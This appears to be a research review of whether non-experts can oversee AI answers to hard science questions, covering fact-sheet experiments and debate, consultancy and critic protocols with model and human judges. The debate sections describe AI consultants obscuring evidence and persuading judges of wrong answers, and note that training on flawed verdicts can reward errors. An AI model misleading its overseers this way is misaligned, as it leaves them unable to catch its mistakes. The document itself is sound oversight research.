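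But an expert may be unable to explain an answer even when they can write it down. A virologist could recognise the likely cause of a failed experiment as people recognise a face, without being able to say how. A model might learn to do the same from many examples in its training text. Its score would then show that it has the skill, but not that it can explain it. This matters for a non-expert overseer, who needs reasons they can check but may get only a correct answer.

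Ho and Berg note that multiple-choice tests generally don't measure *somatic* tacit knowledge, the physical skills people learn by doing, such as how to handle delicate equipment. They add that other kinds of tacit knowledge exist, so a high score should still make someone less sure that tacit knowledge in general holds amateurs back. Physical skills hardly matter for questions like GPQA's, because both the expert and the overseer work at a desk.

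Deciding what to do next is harder for the models than choosing among written statements. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had made a decision, and asked for the next step. The best two agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they already had the knowledge they needed, but they did not identify which part of it mattered.

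## Experiments that give language models the missing facts

Researchers can isolate the effect of the missing facts more easily with a language model than with a person. A model has no memory of earlier attempts, so they can ask it the same question with and without the facts. They can also compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long solution before answering.

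Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, made both comparisons with a method called KRUX. They took two small non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and made three reasoning versions of each by training them on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. One version was trained on about 462,000 solutions to maths problems, another on about 512,000 solutions to science and engineering problems, and the third on both sets.

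KRUX has four steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1 answers a question, and the researchers save its written reasoning.
2. DeepSeek-R1 then goes through that reasoning and lists every fact, definition and mechanism in it, each as a general sentence that doesn't mention the question. Li and colleagues call these sentences knowledge ingredients.
3. The researchers put the list in front of the original question and give both to one of the small models.
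4. They do this with the list in five random orders and average the scores, because the order can affect a model's answer.

A list might give away the answer, so Li and colleagues also made lists from the small models' own reasoning. These lists should contain only what the model had already come up with, so a higher score would mean that the listing step had added something. Scores on GPQA barely changed, with Qwen going from 35.3% to 34.2% and Llama from 28.1% to 29.1%. The researchers also inspected lists from 300 solutions, and none stated the final answer.

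### What the facts added on GPQA

DeepSeek-R1's lists raised every model's score.

| GPQA accuracy | Facts from the model's own reasoning | Facts from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, trained on maths | 39.5% | 53.5% |
| Qwen, trained on science | 41.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen, trained on both | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama, ordinary | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, trained on maths | 36.2% | 53.8% |
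| Llama, trained on science | 39.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama, trained on both | 39.4% | 54.7% |

Ordinary models given a short list of facts from DeepSeek-R1 scored at least 10% higher, in relative terms, than their reasoning versions did without the facts. The lead was about six percentage points over the best reasoning version of Qwen and four over the best one of Llama. For these models, the facts raised scores more than training on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions did.

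Even when every model had DeepSeek-R1's facts, the reasoning versions scored 5 to 11 points higher than the ordinary ones. The gains from facts and reasoning were mostly additive. Facts alone raised Llama's score by 14.5 points, maths training alone raised it by 7, and the two together raised it by almost 25, only about three points more than the sum of the separate gains.

The best models still got about 45% of the questions wrong. Li and colleagues interpret errors that persist after models are given the facts as a sign of limited reasoning, but flawed lists of facts could explain some of them. An earlier version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 72% to 73% on GPQA Diamond when Balachandran and colleagues tested it, so some lists presumably come from incorrect DeepSeek-R1 solutions. Those lists may omit the decisive fact or include a false one.

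### Facts that the models already had

Training on maths problems that included no science improved both models' GPQA scores. Either the maths itself helped with the science questions, or the training made the models better at recalling science they already knew.

Li and colleagues turned the facts in the maths-trained models' solutions into multiple-choice questions. The ordinary Qwen got 72% of these right and the maths-trained Qwen got 73%. For Llama, the figures were 71% and 69%. The maths training had evidently not taught the models these facts. Yet when they gave the ordinary Qwen the list of facts from the maths-trained version, its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, rose from 59.0% to 63.7%.

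So the ordinary models recognised most of the facts when asked about them directly but often failed to recall them while solving a problem. The student with the spring probably did the same with the formula for its energy. Recognising a fact among several options is easier than recalling it, so the 72% figure may overstate how many of the facts the models could have produced unprompted. Still, a good part of what looks like a knowledge gap in these models is a failure to recall, and practice at reasoning makes such failures less common.

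### Choosing the facts is part of the skill

The main objection to KRUX, which applies to any fact sheet, is that whoever chooses the facts has already done some of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's list for each problem contains only the facts it used to solve that problem.

Some lists go further and narrow down the answer. One sample question asks which of four things plays no part in a certain process, and DeepSeek-R1's list includes general statements that two of the four are not directly involved. The list passes the researchers' check because it does not state the answer, but a reader who understood nothing else could guess between two options instead of four. Other lists contain methods as well as facts. For a simple problem about cups and gallons, one list gives the conversion rule and a warning not to stop at the intermediate unit.

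The amount of help also depends on which model writes the list. When a version of Qwen3 extracted the facts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the ordinary Qwen gained 8.5 points on GPQA instead of 13. The lists came from the same solutions, so the difference lies in how each model worded the facts and how much detail it included. The measured size of a knowledge gap therefore depends partly on how the list is written.

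Li and colleagues tested the objection on MMLU-Pro by adding decoys. They mixed each question's facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject and shuffled them all together. The models still gained, but less:

| Points gained on MMLU-Pro | Right facts only | Right facts mixed with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen, trained on science | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Llama, ordinary | 12.8 | 10.4 |
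| Llama, trained on maths | 9.4 | 3.6 |

Across the eight models, the decoys removed 8% to 62% of the gain, so most of the models could use the facts without having them fully sorted first. But picking the right facts out of six short lists is much easier than picking them out of a whole science, and a fact about magnetism is easy to ignore in a problem about heat. The test also used MMLU-Pro, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on GPQA comes from selecting the right facts.

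### Letting the model search for itself

A model that does its own searching gets no help selecting relevant information, which makes it more like GPQA's non-experts. *RAISE* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways for a model to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia while answering GPQA Diamond questions. In plain retrieval, the system searches once, using the whole question as the query, and gives the model the ten closest passages.

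In RAISE, the model splits the question into smaller ones and writes a search query for each. It then rewrites each query to include the reasoning needed for that smaller question. The system discards passages that match the query poorly. The model answers the smaller questions in order, then combines those answers into a final one.

| GPQA Diamond accuracy | Mistral Small 3.1 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
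| No search | 42.4% | 40.9% |
| Plain retrieval | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| Split into steps, no search | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Split into steps, search with each small question | 46.0% | 42.9% |
| RAISE | 51.0% | 48.0% |

With plain retrieval, Mistral answered seven more of the 198 questions correctly, and GPT-4o mini answered one fewer. With RAISE, Mistral answered ten more correctly than with plain retrieval. Differences this small could partly be luck, but RAISE also scored highest with a third model, Llama-3.1-8B. Splitting the question and searching for each part did no better than plain retrieval with Mistral, so RAISE's improvement seems to come from its rewritten queries. Wikipedia evidently contained useful material that the simpler searches missed.

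A non-expert would struggle to write those queries, though. In one example, the small question asks for the reduced mass of a two-atom molecule, which lets physicists treat two moving bodies as one. The rewritten query already contains the formula. Oh and colleagues say that such queries can find helpful passages even when they contain mistakes, but the model still has to know roughly what the right page would say. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the same concern about AI search agents, which may form a likely answer from memory and search mainly to confirm it. Someone who has never studied the subject can't search this way because they have no likely answer to start from.

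Stronger models have scored much higher with search. *FlowSearch* (2025) reports 87.4% on GPQA Diamond for OpenAI's o4-mini with a planned sequence of searches. Li and colleagues measured o4-mini at 74.6% without search, but they used the full GPQA set, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much search helped.

Two studies measured the effect of search on other kinds of question. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 judge 208 scientific claims. The model was right 87.6% of the time from memory and 93.1% with web search. Search can add little when a model already knows this much. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but made models 12.8% worse at declining questions that had no answer. The second effect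 resembles the inflated confidence of people who have just searched the web.

### Same steps, different facts

In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tried to separate facts from reasoning without giving models any facts. Their test has 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The problems in each pair are meant to need the same steps but different knowledge. In one pair, a model has to find the pressure of a gas and the pH of a weak acid. For both, it has to recall a formula, put in the numbers and calculate.

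They gave the problems to five pairs of models. In three of these, a reasoning model faced an ordinary counterpart, and in the other two, the same model ran with its reasoning mode on and off. They counted a gain whenever the reasoning version solved a problem that the ordinary version got wrong. If reasoning makes a model better at carrying out the steps, they argue, the gain should appear on both problems in a pair. If it appears on only one, they attribute it to knowledge. The knowledge-dependence ratio is

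ratio = (pairs with a gain on one problem) / (pairs with a gain on one or both)

In 63 of the 69 pairs with a gain (91%), only one problem improved. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that on short science problems, reasoning mostly helps models retrieve facts.

The conclusion agrees with what KRUX found about recall, but the ratio is weak evidence for it, because one-sided gains can arise without any missing facts. A pair can show a gain on both problems only if the ordinary model failed both. Suppose an ordinary model solves 60% of the problems and the reasoning version solves all of them, purely because it reasons better. If the ordinary model's failures are independent, 48% of pairs will show a gain on one problem and 16% on both. The ratio would be 75%, although knowledge played no part. Abdaljalil and colleagues call the ratio an upper bound.

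Luck pushes the ratio even higher. Switching on reasoning mode fixed 21 answers and spoiled 20 for Qwen3-32B, and fixed 8 and spoiled 9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model's total changed by only one answer, so there may have been no real gain to explain. Across all five comparisons, the reasoning versions gained on 75 problems. If those gains had fallen at random, about two pairs would have improved on both problems and the ratio would have been about 97%. Six pairs improved on both, so gains occurred together somewhat more often than expected by chance. If anything, this suggests an effect of the shared steps or of shared difficulty.

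The two problems in a pair sometimes differ more than they should. In one published example, water flows through a pipe whose diameter changes from 2 cm to 3 cm, and the solver must find the new speed. In the paired problem, gas passes through a membrane whose area changes from 4 cm² to 6 cm². The pipe problem takes an extra step because the solver must square the diameters to compare the areas. A model could therefore fail the pipe problem and solve the membrane problem even if it knew all the facts needed for both.

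IsoSci also covers much easier material than GPQA. Its problems take three to five steps to solve. Of the 144 pairs, 103 are based on MMLU questions and 38 on SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, so few if any come from GPQA.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 19.2 points higher than the non-reasoning GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond but 24.7 points lower on IsoSci. Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest that long derivations help on GPQA while quick recall of formulas helps on IsoSci, and that the choice of test determines whether reasoning looks useful.

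However, o3-mini's scores in their study look too low. It got 60.0% on MMLU science questions, but Li and colleagues measured it at 82.1% on the harder MMLU-Pro, even at its lowest reasoning setting. On GPQA Diamond it got 56.1%, compared with 76% to 78% in Balachandran and colleagues' tests. The low scores seem more likely to come from a fault in how the study ran the model or read its answers than from a real weakness on easy problems. The advantage on GPQA is more believable, and may be larger than 19 points.

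### Sorting questions by what they require

Li and colleagues tried to identify which questions call for reasoning. They started with SciReas, their collection of 15,567 questions from ten existing science tests. They gave these to o3-mini and o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works before it answers, and kept the 1,260 questions that at least one model got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. A model has the same stored knowledge at both settings, so they concluded that the extra reasoning made the difference.

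As a check, they read 80 sampled questions with a wrong and a right solution side by side, and attributed 90% of the failures to poor reasoning rather than missing knowledge. A language model given the same task attributed 91% to poor reasoning. But their recall experiments found that longer reasoning also helps models recall facts, so some questions may have entered the subset because the model remembered something on its longer attempt. Only 41 of the 1,260 questions come from GPQA, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about GPQA in particular. Supplying facts on this subset would be a good test, because questions that depend on reasoning should stay hard, but the KRUX experiments used the ordinary tests.

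In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a classifier, a small model that labels each question as needing mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning. They trained it on medical exam questions that experts had labelled the same way. It put 32.8% of 12,609 questions from 11 biomedical tests in the reasoning group, but only 3.8% (15 of 390) of GPQA's biology and health questions. GPQA has only 78 biology questions, so each was probably counted five times, in which case the reasoning group would contain 3 of the 78.

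The classifier is too crude to establish that GPQA's biology questions almost entirely test knowledge, as this result would suggest. It agreed with the experts' labels 81% of the time, while a rule based only on question length agreed 72% of the time. Reasoning questions in medical exams tend to describe a patient at length, but a hard biology question can be short. If the classifier also mislabels 19% of GPQA's questions, the share that needs reasoning could be above 20%. Human judgement is not much more consistent, since a separate medical expert agreed with the original labels on only 79 of 100 questions.

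Thapa and colleagues also tested whether worked solutions to similar problems help. For each question, they gave Llama-3.1-8B the two most similar questions from a collection, each with its reasoning and answer. On questions the classifier had labelled as reasoning, the model scored 43.5%, compared with 40.7% when it only worked step by step. On knowledge questions, it scored 57.3%, compared with 56.9%. Both gains are small, but the gain is larger on reasoning questions, as one would expect if worked examples mainly teach method.

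### Physics, chemistry and biology

Balachandran and colleagues found a lead in physics of more than 25% among reasoning models on GPQA. The models wrote their longest solutions for chemistry questions, but the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate, and the researchers took it as a sign that the models were struggling. They suggest that many physics questions break down into several simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on knowledge or on field-specific steps, such as working out the stages of a reaction.

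Gemini 2.0 Flash shows a similar gap in Abdaljalil and colleagues' results. With its reasoning mode on, it scored 81% in physics, 38% in chemistry and 68% in biology, and turning the mode off hardly changed the physics and chemistry scores. The biology score is hard to compare with the other two because GPQA Diamond has only 19 biology questions, so one answer changes the score by about five points.

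A model may score poorly in chemistry because it lacks chemical facts, or because it knows every reagent in a synthesis but loses track of which atom is attached to which. The score alone doesn't distinguish these causes, but KRUX could help. If the facts from DeepSeek-R1 raised chemistry scores much more than physics scores, that would support the idea that chemistry questions mainly test knowledge. The published GPQA figures combine the three subjects, so they don't allow this comparison.

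### From models to people

The ordinary Llama and Qwen scored 28% and 35% on GPQA without help, close to the non-experts' 34%. However, the gain of about 13 or 14 points that the models got from a fact sheet may not carry over to people. The non-experts already had the web, while the models had only their memory, and similar scores can come from very different weaknesses.

The models were trained on far more scientific text than any person has read. They recognised about 70% of the facts in solutions written by their maths-trained versions. A physicist would probably recognise far fewer of the facts behind a chemistry question, so people have more to gain from a list of the facts. GPQA's non-experts were also highly educated, and may well reason better than a small model once they have the facts.

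However, a list helps only a reader who understands it. One of the ingredients is that hyperfine structure in EPR spectroscopy comes from interactions between unpaired electrons and the spins of nuclei. All of these terms appear many times in a language model's training data. A biologist might need half a page of explanation to use that sentence, and someone with no scientific training would need much more. A fact sheet for people would have to be longer, and the added explanation would teach more of the method.

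The models in these experiments also answered questions themselves, whereas an overseer starts with an answer that an AI has proposed. Thapa and colleagues came closer to the overseer's situation by starting a model's response with a wrong option and a statement that the model wasn't sure. The ordinary Llama's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 34.5% on knowledge questions and from 36.0% to 18.7% on reasoning questions. The stronger o4-mini was almost unaffected. If people behave like the weaker model, a wrong answer from an AI would mislead them most where they cannot follow the reasoning. Their unaided test scores would then overstate how well they can oversee an AI.

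The procedure would be easy to use with people. DeepSeek-R1 can list the facts behind all 448 GPQA questions at little cost, and specialists would then only have to correct the lists.

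## Debate experiments with judges who lack the text or the skill

Unlike a fact sheet, which comes from a researcher who wants the overseer to succeed, a debate comes from two AI systems, one of which is usually defending a wrong answer, so the judge has to decide which claims to accept. Researchers have tested debate with judges who could not see a text, judges who saw everything but reasoned less well than the debaters, and judges who knew little about the subject. Debate has helped most consistently when the judge could not see the text.

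### Stories the judge could not read

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two early experiments with human debaters and judges, using questions about QuALITY stories. Kenton and colleagues report that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used stronger human debaters and found that judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the judges' mistakes in the human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A debater has more difficulty obscuring evidence because the opponent can quote it.

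Khan and colleagues then found that debate worked with language models as debaters and people as judges. Debate beat consultancy both when the judges only read the arguments (p = 0.001) and when they could also ask questions (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make the judges more accurate, but their confidence helped indicate which verdicts were correct. When the researchers set aside debate verdicts held with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and send the remaining 35% for a second check.

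In these debates, a program checks whether each quotation appears in the story and marks it for the judge. Kenton and colleagues point to a result from Khan's team suggesting that the checked quotations contributed more to judges' accuracy than the arguments did. Judges who saw only the quotations did better than judges who also saw the arguments. More rounds of debate did not improve accuracy either. When judges chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations.

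All this is what one would expect if the judges had a knowledge gap and little else.

In an example from the later work of Kenton and colleagues, the judge must decide whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct, and only the debaters have the encyclopaedia article. Both quote the same sentence, which states that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One debater argues that this makes them the same structure, and the other argues that it makes them separate. Anyone who can read English can settle the question from that sentence. In a debate about quantum chemistry, a layperson might still be unable to tell which debater is right after reading the sentence they both quote.

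### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether debate still helps when the debaters' advantage is skill. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets and kept the right answer and one wrong answer per question. In three sets (QuALITY stories, encyclopaedia articles and a special version of GPQA), the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In five others, which covered exam questions, common misconceptions, formal logic, school mathematics and ordinary GPQA, everyone saw the same material. The ninth set used questions with images, which everyone could see.

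Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, who argued for three rounds with at most 150 words per turn. The judges were four language models from 2024. Three were weaker than the debaters, and the fourth was Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Each judge also answered the questions without a debate, so that the researchers could tell whether debate helped.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | The same comparison, nothing hidden |
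|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger debater to learn from. The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are weak evidence that debate helps with a gap in skill. With four judges tested, one result at p = 0.037 would not be very surprising even if debate had no effect. The two judges' results are also too similar to suggest that debate works for one and fails for the other.

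Even on questions about a hidden text, debate was second best, because every judge did better when it could read the text itself. So when an overseer can be given the document, that works better than a debate about it.

Debate beat consultancy on the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues tried to improve debate by adding more rounds, giving the judge example debates, and choosing the most persuasive of four drafts, but none of these had much effect. When asking judges to reason in writing before the verdict had any effect, it tended to make their verdicts worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges who write out their own reasoning pay less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. They also suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models trained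 mostly to answer questions directly.

### Letting the AI choose its answer

When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant defend whichever answer it thought right, it chose correctly on 84% of the questions where no text was hidden from the judge. The judges mostly accepted its answer, whether or not it was right. In the matching form of debate, one debater chose its answer and an opponent had to defend the other. The judges then rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

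These two effects can cancel out in an overall score. Suppose the AI is right 84% of the time, and that a judge in a consultancy accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 15% of its wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is

0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.15 ≈ 82%

Suppose that in a debate the judge accepts 88% of the right answers and rejects 45% of the wrong ones. The accuracy is

0.84 × 0.88 + 0.16 × 0.45 ≈ 81%

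These rates are invented, but they show how two protocols with nearly equal scores can differ in how many of the AI's mistakes the judge approves. The first judge approves 85% of them and the second 55%. If a developer trained the AI on the verdicts, the second judge would reward far fewer errors.

Judges in the experiment were also less accurate when the AI consultant had chosen a wrong answer itself than when researchers had told it to defend one. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the consultant chooses wrongly on the harder questions, while assigned wrong answers fall on easy and hard questions alike. An oversight experiment that only assigns wrong answers may therefore overestimate how well judges catch an AI's own mistakes.

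### The two versions of GPQA

GPQA appears twice among the nine tasks. In the closed version, the judge and the debaters see the question and the two answers. In the other version, the debaters also receive an expert's detailed explanation of the right answer and must quote from it, while the judge sees only the parts they quote. Because the questions are the same, the two versions seem to allow a clean comparison between a gap in skill and a gap in information.

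However, an expert's explanation contains both facts and reasoning. For the very dilute acid, it might state that "water itself releases hydrogen ions" and then set up and solve the charge balance. A debater with this explanation can quote the fact, the method or both. If judges did better on this version, it would be unclear whether the fact or the method had helped them, so comparing the two versions cannot separate a knowledge gap from a reasoning gap.

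The explanation affects the debaters as well as the judge. Debaters who have it know which answer is right and why. On the closed version, they have to solve the question themselves, and when they can't, neither has much to teach the judge. Arguing for the wrong answer is also harder when the only text to quote from explains the right one.

Faulty questions are a further complication, because Kenton and colleagues used the full set, not only Diamond. If the answer key is wrong, a good argument in the closed version may lead the judge to reject the keyed answer and lose a point. In the other version, the expert's explanation presumably defends the keyed answer, and the judge gets the point for believing it.

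The published significance tests pool all the tasks of one type, so we can't tell from them how closely either version of GPQA follows the general pattern. A better comparison would split each explanation into facts and steps, with one pair of debaters allowed to quote only the facts and another only the steps. Comparing the judges' scores would then reveal which kind of help they had lacked. The judges would also need web access, which none of these models had, because without it even the closed version leaves out what makes GPQA's questions Google-proof.

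### When the judge gets the logic wrong

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles that each list some premises, such as "Fae is a cat", and ask whether a conclusion follows. Each puzzle contains every fact the judge needs, so missing information can't explain a wrong answer.

In 11 of the 12, the judge failed because of its own logical errors. In the twelfth, the debater with the right answer argued badly. The losing debater had often identified the exact flaw in the opponent's case, but the judge still chose the opponent. In these cases, debate had narrowed the dispute to one step, and the judge misjudged that step, which the theory of debate assumes does not happen.

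The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the winning debater had read it in a way that suited the wrong answer. In two, the debater with the right answer argued poorly, and in two more an inattentive judge let the winner draw attention to only part of the question. One involved another error of logic. Only one of the 24 debates depended on something the judge would have had to look up.

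A search engine would therefore have helped this judge in about one of every 24 failures. That figure depends on the two tasks, since neither relies on specialist facts, and the judge was the same model as the debaters. The analysis also left out debates that the judge decided correctly, so it cannot show how often a well-aimed objection succeeds. But it is direct evidence that a reasoning gap can persist despite a good debate.

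### A critic who knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues found a clearer benefit from debate on tasks where no information was hidden from the judge. In their version, one model proposes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees and why, so neither has to defend a view it doesn't hold. The judge, a weaker model, then labels the solution right or wrong. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

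The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning with patterns on grids. Like the logic puzzles, the ARC puzzles require hardly any outside knowledge, so when a judge cannot solve them, the main reason is a gap in reasoning.

The researchers measured the judges with macro-F1 instead of accuracy. F1 for a label, such as "wrong", combines the share of solutions given that label that deserve it with the share of solutions deserving the label that get it. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 for "right" and F1 for "wrong". If 80 of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all 100, the judge's accuracy is 80%, but F1 is 0.89 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so macro-F1 is only about 0.44.

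| Judge and task | Judge solves alone | Debater solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked the claims: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 65% | 74% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, grids | 13% | 63% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.5, grids | 29% | 61% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B, programs | 59% | 68% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
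| Qwen3-4B, programs | 52% | 65% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. The first judge's gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat that as the more reliable figure. In the first and fourth rows, the debater solves about nine percentage points more problems than the judge, yet one judge gained a lot from debate and the other almost nothing. So a simple difference in ability does not predict whether debate will work.

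Debate succeeded in the three pairings where the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could after seeing the solution alone. It failed in the other two, where the critic was no better at this than the judge. The judges in those two pairings also tended to stop checking once a critic was present, and summarised the critic's opinion without testing it. In the three successful pairings, the judges nearly always did some verification of their own. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking occurred in the same three pairings, the experiment cannot show whether one matters more than the other.

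The successful judges mainly stopped approving wrong solutions. The critic gave them something concrete to test, such as an input on which a program would fail or a grid that did not fit the proposed rule. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals changed 1% to 6% of verdicts. Giving the judge a second consultant instead of a critic did not help with the programs.

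This is the best evidence so far that a critic can make up for a gap in reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash solved only about one puzzle in eight by itself, but became a much better judge of solutions with a critic's help. However, counterexamples are unusually easy to check, because a judge can follow one input through a program without understanding the rest of it. If an answer in organic chemistry relies on a reaction that would not occur, the critic can say so, but a layperson may have no equally simple way to check.

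The judges that benefited also ended within three points of the critic's own score, so the debate only brought them up to the critic's level. That works well when the critic is honest, and these critics had no incentive to mislead because the researchers did not train them to win.

### People who did not know the facts

Two teams have tested debate on people without hiding a text from them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave 507 people statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued every side.

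In one example, participants choose between two accounts of US policy in the 1970s. In the first, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. In the second, it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who has heard of Concorde has a good chance of answering correctly, and anyone else could find the answer online within a minute. The knowledge gap exists because the researchers told participants not to use the internet or any other source. The questions are much easier than Google-proof ones.

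Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not rise after a consultancy. This main result comes from 92 of the 507 people, because the total covers five experiments.

| What participants did between the two answers | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
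| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and that group started unusually low. Guessing gives 50% on average, so some of the rise may be a drift back towards chance. No group answered twice with nothing in between, which would have measured that drift. The final 57.6% is 53 people out of 92, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so alone it does not show that the group ended up better than guessing.

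The evidence is stronger when the groups are combined. Three of them, 324 people in all, answered the same question immediately before and after a debate. Before the debate 157 people (48%) answered correctly, and afterwards 190 (59%) did. In all, 58 people changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and 25 changed from right to wrong. The gain of about ten points, with a margin of error of about five, is a fairer estimate than 16. About two people in five still had the wrong answer after the debate.

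Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy stayed about the same. However, the consultant was arguing for an assigned answer, and half of those answers were false.

The second study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. Half of its 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and half were sceptical of it. Each judged several claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The debaters, both GPT-4o, had reference sources to cite. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

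Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. Both groups improved by about seven points after a debate, and the leads differ because consultancy made the mainstream group worse and the sceptics slightly better. When a person had the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the person kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

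Both experiments suggest that debate moderately helps people who lack the facts. Neither shows how people would do on a question that takes several steps to answer. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions have difficult content but a simple structure.

### People with a search engine

A literature search found no study in which people judged debates on GPQA questions with web access. The closest match is *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), in which people could research an AI's answers online. The questions came from surgery, two branches of law, and Lojban, an artificial language with few speakers. The researchers reworded questions or wrote new ones so that nobody could find an answer by pasting the question into a search engine.

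Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions. For each question, they first gave their own estimate, then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written.

The participants answered correctly 74% of the time without the list of points to check and 73% with it. They would have scored 75% by doing no research and agreeing with the AI on every question. The points may have been poor, since experts judged that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

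Doing research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think participants took evidence for any one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. A wrong answer in law or surgery usually contains many true statements, and a search will confirm those. Some participants earned $15 for every right answer, so they had good reason to be careful. Fisher's experiments had shown a related effect, that searching inflates people's confidence in their own explanations.

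Another ten people answered the questions using only the web. They averaged 73%, the same as people who had seen the AI's answer, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but seeing an answer first may help weak researchers and keep strong ones from finding the correct answer.

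These questions were also much easier for the participants than GPQA's are for non-experts. With two options, a score of 73% corresponds to knowing about 46% of the answers and guessing the rest. The same correction gives about 12% for GPQA's non-experts. People in this study could often find what they needed. If they still failed to catch an AI's errors, there is little reason to expect non-experts to do better on questions where searching hardly helps.

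In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people could question a model but not search the web. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to about 70%, again below the model's own 75%. Half first read an argument for each of the two answers, as in a very short debate. The arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy, but people who read them did better on the questions the model got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had seen the same pattern in weaker model judges when one debater chose which answer to argue for.

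Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the exam questions from the 2022 sandwiching experiment, where people with a model had outscored the model alone. Participants were less often right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. A possible explanation is that successful participants answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which requires no ability to judge its reasoning. People may also have talked longer about the harder questions, so the finding is only suggestive. But if the explanation is right, the method would stop working with an AI that knows everything its overseers know.

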